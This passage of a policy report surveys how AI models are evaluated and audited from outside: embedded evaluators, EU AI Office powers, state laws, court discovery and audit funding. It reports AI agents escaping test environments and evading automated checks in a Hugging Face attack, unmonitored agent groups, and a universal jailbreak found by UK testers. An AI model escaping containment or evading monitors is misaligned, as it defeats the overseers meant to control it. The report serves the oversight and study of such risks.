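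Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. The three researchers have an obvious interest in their version of events. OpenAI declined to go into details because it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal for an employer but means that nobody else can test its account.

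In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and later signed the four agreements.

The dismissals could still make embedded evaluation less effective. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, and employees may keep quiet if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

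A list of approved contacts might help a little, since employees on it know they are allowed to talk, but it doesn't help an employee who knows about a problem and isn't on the list.

### What inside access adds and what it costs

The main advantage of working inside an AI company is that evaluators don't have to know in advance what to ask for. The Hugging Face investigators depended on OpenAI to select transcripts, and the first selection left out most of the agents' activity. Evaluators with employee-like access could have searched the records themselves, and might have come across a message board or an unmonitored group of agents that nobody had thought to mention.

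Inside access also lets evaluators follow a problem from one system to another. If they find a suspicious transcript, they can look up how the training process scored it, whether a monitor raised an alarm and what the staff did next. A remote evaluator would normally have to request each of these records separately, and the company could refuse any request.

These advantages depend on broad access. An evaluator who works in the company's office but can see only agreed records and speak only to approved employees is in much the same position as a remote evaluator who has been given many documents. METR's terms at Anthropic are therefore more promising than Apollo Research's at OpenAI, although Apollo Research will still see training records that outsiders have rarely been able to examine.

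Working inside a company doesn't make evaluators' tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test settings. Embedded evaluators can reduce this problem by studying how models behave in the company's daily work, but the public may use the models quite differently.

The arrangement also makes evaluators more dependent on the company. METR's team uses Anthropic's computers, and companies can often see what people do on computers they own. Evaluators might hesitate to open a sensitive file if they think the company will notice. According to Boero, a barrier separates the team from METR's other researchers. This presumably helps protect Anthropic's secrets, as CNA mentions that developers fear evaluators could carry information to rivals. But it also means the six evaluators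 can't freely ask their colleagues to check their reasoning.

An evaluator who spends months working beside a company's researchers may also come to like them, or hope to join them. Bak-Coleman complains that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard covers current employment but not recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. He imagines a company offering its evaluator four times his current salary, plus shares. Embedded evaluators seem especially likely to get such offers, because the company can see how good they are.

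These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for questions about training and internal safeguards, which remote evaluators can hardly investigate. They are harder to justify for questions that an outsider can answer with the released model. A company could also use the presence of respected evaluators to reassure the public about matters they never examined, so the evaluators' right to describe the limits of their work is one of the most valuable terms in these agreements. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe these limits, and Apollo Research insisted on the same right at OpenAI.

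However, evaluators can't make a company keep a voluntary promise. OpenAI's November agreements fell short of what Altman had pledged in September, and Mowshowitz observed that nobody was forcing the company to offer anything.

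## Regulators, state institutes and courts: who can compel access

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Some public bodies have the legal power to demand code, data or a model without a company's consent, but that power is useful only if they have staff who can examine what they receive. Few public bodies have both the power and the staff.

### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

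The EU's AI Act distinguishes between general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and AI systems, which are the products companies build from models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office normally starts by requesting information. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the provision that lets the Commission request the documentation the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official text of this power, allows access through a programming interface or other technical means,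 "including source code".

That text doesn't mention a model's weights, but the European Commission's more detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) do. The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model. Its evaluators can inspect and change the system's state while they use it, and can have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. If they needed to see a model's architecture, they could require the developer to show it, which METR's team at Anthropic could not do.

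The rules also let the Commission prevent some ways of obstructing an evaluation. It can set a minimum connection speed, so a developer can't meet its obligation by offering access too slow for large tests. It can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

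The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. If they did, the Commission couldn't appoint METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that know the leading companies' models best, because they have all recently made agreements with those companies.

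### The first requests and the dispute over testing

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but that developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions.

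The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. In early November, it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which had occurred in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explains that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even when the law requires reporting.

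It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, complain that it leaves Europeans unprotected during testing.

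Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. If the sceptics are right, the Commission could demand the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol but might have no right to examine the unreleased model, which caused most of the damage.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

According to the Commission's own figures in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the total at about 125 and quotes Benifei's view that this is nowhere near enough. NCC Group needed ten consultants to review a single Google service, so a unit of about 40 people that also has to read dozens of companies' replies could probably run only a few thorough evaluations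 at a time.

The think tank Pour Demain also considers the planned staffing inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes early recruiting successes, with staff coming from Google and the UK AI Security Institute, but also long vacancies in senior posts. The AI Office has since filled one of those posts by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

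The Commission is partly making up for the shortage by hiring contractors. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes a group of two consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, along with LNE, France's national testing laboratory. The group will develop ways to measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and will assess particular models when the AI Office asks. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it may have to test models on the developers' machines.

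Legal powers don't guarantee quick access either. The EU waited months to test Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, because of US export control orders. Much of that wait came before the Commission's powers took effect, but an EU official told AFP that the problem could recur. A developer that received an access request from the Commission and an export ban from the US government would have to disobey one of them.

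Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but argues that it isn't enough, because a safety claim also depends on decisions such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. A Commission evaluator could read every test result and still not know why the developer had stopped at 1,000 tests. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these decisions, so that outsiders can see and compare them.

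### High-risk systems and the bodies that certify them

The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of how they are used, for example to decide who gets a job or a loan. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products already on sale, supervise most of these systems. For a bank's lending system, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor.

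If the supervisor suspects that a lending system treats women unfairly, it can get full access to the documentation and the training and testing data under Article 74 of the EU AI Act. To get the source code, it has to show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests based on the data and documents have failed to settle the matter. Seeking data before code may be sensible in a fairness audit, since Goyal and colleagues found that more data helped such audits more than deeper access did.

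But the supervisor can't yet enforce those requirements. An amendment to the Act, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, which Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, sets out:

| Duties | When they apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Now; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
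| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on practices such as manipulation and unfair scoring of people | Now |
| Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

Even after those dates, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt until their developers significantly change the design. A bank that starts using a lending system in November 2027 and doesn't change it could therefore avoid the requirements indefinitely.

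Notified bodies check some systems before they go on sale. They are testing and certification organisations that national authorities have approved, and many already certify products such as medical devices. Annex VII of the Act gives them full access to the training and test data. They can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only if every other reasonable method has proved insufficient.

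Among the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body's approval. Developers of hiring and lending systems do their own assessments. Bodies that already certify other products have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the Act, so the number of organisations with suitable staff is still uncertain.

The amendment also gave the AI Office a stronger role in supervising products that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. AI Office officials can enter the developer's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order the developer to keep data it would normally delete, which could be decisive for an investigator if the developer stores conversations for only 30 days. If a developer resists, the AI Office can charge a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily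 turnover.

But the right to enter covers only premises in the EU, and the leading developers keep most of their researchers in the United States. The AI Office can inspect remotely, but an official on a video call sees only what the company chooses to show. NCC Group's reviewers faced a similar limit when Google shared a screen with them.

### The British and American institutes

Unlike the AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' agreement. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is well funded, and by its own count it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

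The institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what expertise can achieve without legal powers. Transformer reported that its experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the model's protections against misuse for hacking. But when OpenAI changed those protections, the institute had no right to insist on a proper retest or to make OpenAI wait for one.

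Voluntary access has sometimes worked better than Europe's legal route. In April, the British institute had access to Mythos while European governments and central banks worried about being left out. A developer may be more willing to share a model with a body that has a record of useful testing and no power to fine it, but the developer can also end that access when it chooses.

The American counterpart has neither strong powers nor many staff. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department, and companies agreed to share information with it voluntarily. It later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and this year the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

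CAISSI has also been unstable. In April, the government dismissed a new director within days of hiring him. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in. Some staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. According to two former officials, the government recently asked CAISSI's officials to also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders can't judge which is happening while the reports remain unpublished.

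### State laws and bills in Congress

No US federal statute requires developers to submit models for safety testing, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a model, to describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use an evaluator or give the state power to inspect a model.

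SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

- Somebody dies or suffers an injury because the developer lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with its weights.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
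- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Goyal and colleagues say the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger the duty because the law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were taking part in a test. The agents' attempts to evade automated checks arguably met the part about deception, since the benchmark tested hacking skills and not honesty, but a regulator would still have to show that those attempts made a catastrophe materially more likely.

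New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is modelled largely on California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an AI office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has long experience of examining banks, but examining a model is quite different. An Illinois bill would go further and provide for checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, endorsed the bill in April.

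The strongest federal proposal for compelled access is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those who deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Under the bill, the department would encourage independent third-party assessments, but there is little detail on the qualifications assessors would need. The department may be better prepared than CAISI because its national laboratories employ many experts in computing and nuclear weapons, but it would still need specialists in evaluating AI models.

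Other federal bills would require companies to undergo audits. Congress could also override state AI laws, and in April, Representative Jay Obernolte said he was close to releasing a proposal to do so. If a federal law cancelled SB 53's reporting duty without replacing it, the public would depend even more on what developers chose to disclose.

### What courts can order

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. If a company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. A company can't withhold its code or data from the other side's experts just because the material is confidential, since a protective order usually limits who may see it.

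The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other newspapers brought similar cases. OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines, after more than 150 hours of searching. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, so the experts had to repeat a lot of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

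The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November, she ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, with users' identities removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, and proposed to search the sample itself and supply only the relevant ones. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

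A sample of that size can reveal rare behaviour. If ChatGPT reproduced a news article in one conversation in 100,000, the experts could expect to find about 200 examples. The full sample also protects the experts from a poor choice of search terms, a problem METR's team had at OpenAI.

Discovery is slow, however. The newspapers waited more than two years after the first lawsuit for the court to uphold the order on the logs over OpenAI's objections. Experts can use the material only for the case, and the public may never see it. Discovery also requires a legal claim, and a worry that a model might be dangerous isn't usually enough.

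Governments can bring claims too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Through discovery, the state could seek internal records of incidents that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. Prosecutors can also demand evidence before trial. Florida sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a man used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting at Florida State University.

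### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Experts who obtain a company's source code may still be unable to tell whether it is the code that customers use. The UK had this problem for years with the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied much of the equipment in British telephone networks. In 2010, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held British security clearances. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, oversaw the centre's work. Every year, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

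The staff could read Huawei's source code, and in 2018 alone they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, they found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily have left it in others.

However, the oversight board reported in 2018 that the centre couldn't be confident that the code it examined was exactly the code running in British networks. The centre's staff couldn't check this by compiling the code themselves, because Huawei's builds were not reproducible. In 2019 the board blamed badly managed build machines, poor tracking of software components, and outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code.

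The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Careless engineering was enough to prevent a cleared, experienced team from answering a basic question. The board concluded that it could give only limited assurance about national security risks.

The government could at least act on its doubts, and in July 2020 it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was new American sanctions, which would have forced Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips and made the centre's job even harder.

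Commission evaluators could face a similar problem with an AI model. A developer might give them the weights and code of one version while its customers used another. The July rules allow evaluators access to the hosting machines, where they could compare a fingerprint of the weights in use with a fingerprint of the copy they had tested. They would need to do the same for the filters and standing instructions around the model, which a developer can change at any time, including after the evaluators leave.

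## Supplying, paying for and supervising outside checkers

The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but it has to compete with everyone else for the few people who can examine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) estimated that specialised non-profits and state institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing the safety of the most advanced AI. It put Apollo Research's staff at 15 to 20. If Apollo is still that size, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are about a third of its staff.

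METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024, and CNBC reported in October 2026 that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its income has grown much faster. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round.

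The wider commercial market is less specialised. The British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024, of which only 84 specialised in it. It estimated that the 524 firms added about £1 billion to the economy. They include general consultancies, few of which could have found the noise error in Backpropagation Clipping.

### Private auditors under public supervision

Companies already let financial auditors and security testers see confidential material under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues think companies could give AI safety auditors similar access. Private organisations can pay enough to attract specialists and can adapt quickly, both of which governments find hard. Public authorities would decide who qualifies as an auditor and punish negligent auditors. This arrangement would prevent any one government from controlling all scrutiny of AI.

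The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit gives and how far the auditors relied on the company's word:

| Level | Time | What auditors get | What they could still miss | Feasible from | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, and some documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
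| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems outside their samples; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice and tamper-evident logs throughout | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

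The costs are loose estimates. The dates are forecasts from January, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

Suppose a company claims that its monitor watches every AI agent it runs. At AAL-1, the auditors would probably have to accept the company's own list of agents. At AAL-2, they could compare samples of the monitor's records with other logs and interview the engineers. This should reveal carelessness, but a group of agents outside the samples could go unnoticed. At AAL-3, they would account for the company's computing power and look for processors doing unexplained work. At AAL-4, they would allow for the company falsifying those accounts too, and would visit its data centres at short notice.

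AAL-1 is clearly feasible. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report among the first audits at that level. METR's present access at Anthropic could probably support an AAL-2 audit, but not an AAL-3 audit. AAL-3 requires white-box access, which in this scheme includes access to the model's architecture, and METR's team can't see that.

AAL-4, the highest assurance level, would rely on remote attestation, tamper-evident logs and formally verified software. Auditors could therefore reach it only after someone had checked those mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues want audit teams to attack the mechanisms as part of their work.

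They propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their credentials. A government would have final approval of its standards, but the body could pay higher salaries than a government department. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Most of the safeguards against capture concern the board, which would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could have the right to appoint and remove board members.

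The model for supervising outside checkers is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. The board has only partly improved auditing, and its inspectors still complain of auditors who tick boxes and risk missing deeper problems. Elsewhere, EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits have a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, so they reserve that task for the upper levels.

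This design does well on expertise, because a lead auditor could hire a cryptographer to examine a proof system and a hardware specialist to examine an enclave, while taking responsibility for the whole audit. Access is weaker, because a private firm sees only what a contract or law entitles it to see. Independence is the main weakness as long as companies choose and pay their auditors. Several of the proposal's co-authors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

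A correct audit can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate name the software version and settings it covers, and expire when either changes. This would be fairly easy for an enclave service such as WhatsApp's Private Processing. The certificate could name the fingerprint of the approved software image, and anyone could see from the public log when Meta had replaced that image. It would be much harder to do this for a claim about a company's safety culture.

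### California's registry

California has gone furthest towards such a system. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state before they assess the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Their reports must state the audit's limitations, such as material gaps in the auditor's access. Auditors can't evaluate their own work and must keep their evidence for ten years.

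The second law lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that neither law requires developers to have an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, the developer's audit is relevant but not conclusive. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have gone much further by making courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier.

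The registry was originally due by January 2029, but Newsom ordered officials to open it in 2027. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting up its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create similar organisations nationally.

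The registry will not cover every check on a software mechanism. For example, if no state law requires a company to use differential privacy, an audit of the company's epsilon may fall outside the law's definition. The state must also publish a statement that registration isn't an endorsement, although companies will probably advertise it as one.

### Public bodies in the lead

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that governments should do more of the auditing work. They compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American, and looked at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies do much of the work in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors.

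Public bodies tended to be more involved where the potential harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verification were all high. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality". Public bodies also tended to be more involved in industries with few companies. The study's three-step method for choosing auditors is based on these findings and can be applied to WhatsApp's Private Processing.

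**Step 1: How critical is the audit?** The audit is moderately critical. A backdoor could expose the messages of a great many people, including friends of the user who never agreed to let an AI model summarise what they wrote, and verification takes months of expert work. But security engineers understand most of the likely attacks, and the confidential material is company secrets rather than something like instructions for making a weapon.

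Security firms such as Trail of Bits and NCC Group already have staff with the skills to check these mechanisms. Few regulators do, but a regulator can have legal powers to obtain code that a company would rather not show.

A regulator and the firms would develop the audit together. The regulator would then pick a firm from an approved pool to examine the code, and the regulator would judge the results.

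The same consultants might do the same work, but Meta would no longer be their client. This could change what happens after they find a fault. For example, the regulator could decide whether Meta's 90-day limit on approvals of old software was acceptable.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in white-box searches for dangerous abilities, because experts disagree about the risks, the potential harm is enormous and the findings could help an attacker. They recommend leaving most black-box tests and security audits to private firms under public oversight.

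The case for a public body is that it can have the power to insist on seeing a model, doesn't need the developer's business, and can keep secrets that a government would be unwilling to share with a private firm. But Stein and colleagues measured who audits in each industry, not how well the audits work. In aviation, their example of strong public involvement, US regulators let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. A public body with too few experts of its own may come to rely on an AI developer in much the same way.

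Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, far more than the AI Office's safety unit has. Governments hire slowly and pay less than AI companies, so a public body is likely to be the slowest design to set up. Public bodies can also come under political pressure, and critics fear this has happened to the American institute.

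Sharing the work with private firms reduces the need for staff but can bring back conflicts of interest. In 2025, the American institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. Developers could then have Scale AI run the tests, and could choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Later that year, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. A developer competing with Meta might reasonably hesitate to give Scale AI an unreleased model, so a public body would have to keep reviewing who owns the firms it uses.

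### Open scrutiny with legal protection

Nobody hired the researchers who found the flaws in Swiss Post's voting system or worked out Apple's epsilon. Governments could encourage more of this work by protecting researchers from retaliation and requiring companies to address what they find.

Researchers need protection because AI companies' terms of service often forbid the behaviour that researchers want to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a company would notice a criminal who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over 20 accounts. An evaluator with the company's permission can't test this realistically, because the company would know which accounts to expect, but a researcher who tries it without permission could lose all 20 accounts or be sued.

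Brundage and colleagues want a safe harbour, a rule that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they test in good faith, report flaws responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive data. If a company disputed this, someone would decide afterwards whether the researcher had met the conditions.

Hired auditors may also need protection from lawsuits. A company could sue an auditor whose honest report caused its share price to fall, and most auditors are far poorer than the companies they examine, so they might refuse to work on the riskiest systems. But if the protection were so broad that neither the developer nor a careless auditor was liable for harm the audit should have prevented, victims would have nobody to sue.

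Without waiting for a law, companies could publish what they permit outside checkers to do, open a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate. A legal duty would also bind the companies least inclined to do this. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a precedent for such a duty, will require makers of software and connected devices to provide a contact address for reports of security flaws.

A duty to receive reports would have to include a duty to answer them. Otherwise, a known problem can remain for years, as one did in Opacus. Reports would be harder to ignore if the company had a deadline to reply and the person reporting had a right to publish if the company missed it.

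Open scrutiny offers the greatest independence, because these researchers don't need a company's money or goodwill. It can also attract unusual expertise. But its speed is unpredictable, and no one has to look at any particular mechanism, so a dull but important one may go unexamined for years. The greatest limitation is access. A safe harbour protects people who study what they can already reach, such as open code, an app on their own phone or a public model, but it doesn't let them into a data centre to see how a company trained a closed model.

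### Who should pay

All these designs need funding, including open scrutiny, since academics need salaries and computing power. The amounts are small for the industry. At the costs above, annual AAL-2 audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost about $6 million. METR's $71 million would pay for more than 100 AAL-1 audits, or more than two for each person it employs. The harder problem is paying auditors without making them want to please the company.

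| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company it concerns | The money is available at once | Auditors who hope for more work have a reason to be lenient |
| All developers, through a levy or pooled fund | No single company controls an auditor's income | Developers may try to control the fund |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about harm they have agreed to cover |
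| Philanthropists | Auditors don't need the industry's money | Donors have their own priorities and can stop giving |
| The state | Auditors answer to the public | Budgets and political priorities change |

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators. Anthropic has said the work is too urgent to wait for a better system, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

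The usual remedy in accounting is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, typically to 10 or 15%. This doesn't suit an industry with so few large companies. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the accord and they all paid it the same amount, each would provide about 17% of its income. It would need other clients to meet even the 15% limit.

A pooled fund is more promising, and experimental evidence supports it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory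 met the pollution limit. The factories also reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that the source of the money was decisive. The inspectors could also remeasure a chimney to see whether the auditor had lied. Supervisors could do the same for some software mechanisms, for example by recomputing a hash chain or repeating a privacy attack. They would find it much harder to check an auditor's judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users.

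A levy could be low. At 0.1% of revenue, a company with $10 billion in sales would pay $10 million, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits. But a pooled fund helps only if someone other than the developer also chooses the auditor. If developers could still pick from a list, auditors would compete for their favour.

Insurers could be good at pricing ordinary failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. Brundage and colleagues doubt that insurance can do as much about the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether.

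Philanthropy pays for much of today's non-profit evaluation and lets METR refuse payment from the companies it assesses. It also exposes evaluators to criticism over their donors and friends. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned with the dangers of AI. Such ties could make an evaluator's reports easier for a hostile government or company to dismiss, even though they don't show that its results are wrong.

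### Training, accreditation and conflicts of interest

More money will help only if there are people to hire. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills and could use the income. Under the accreditation scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, all accredited auditors would learn the basics of AI systems, auditing methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in fields such as information security, biosecurity or evaluating models' abilities. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit.

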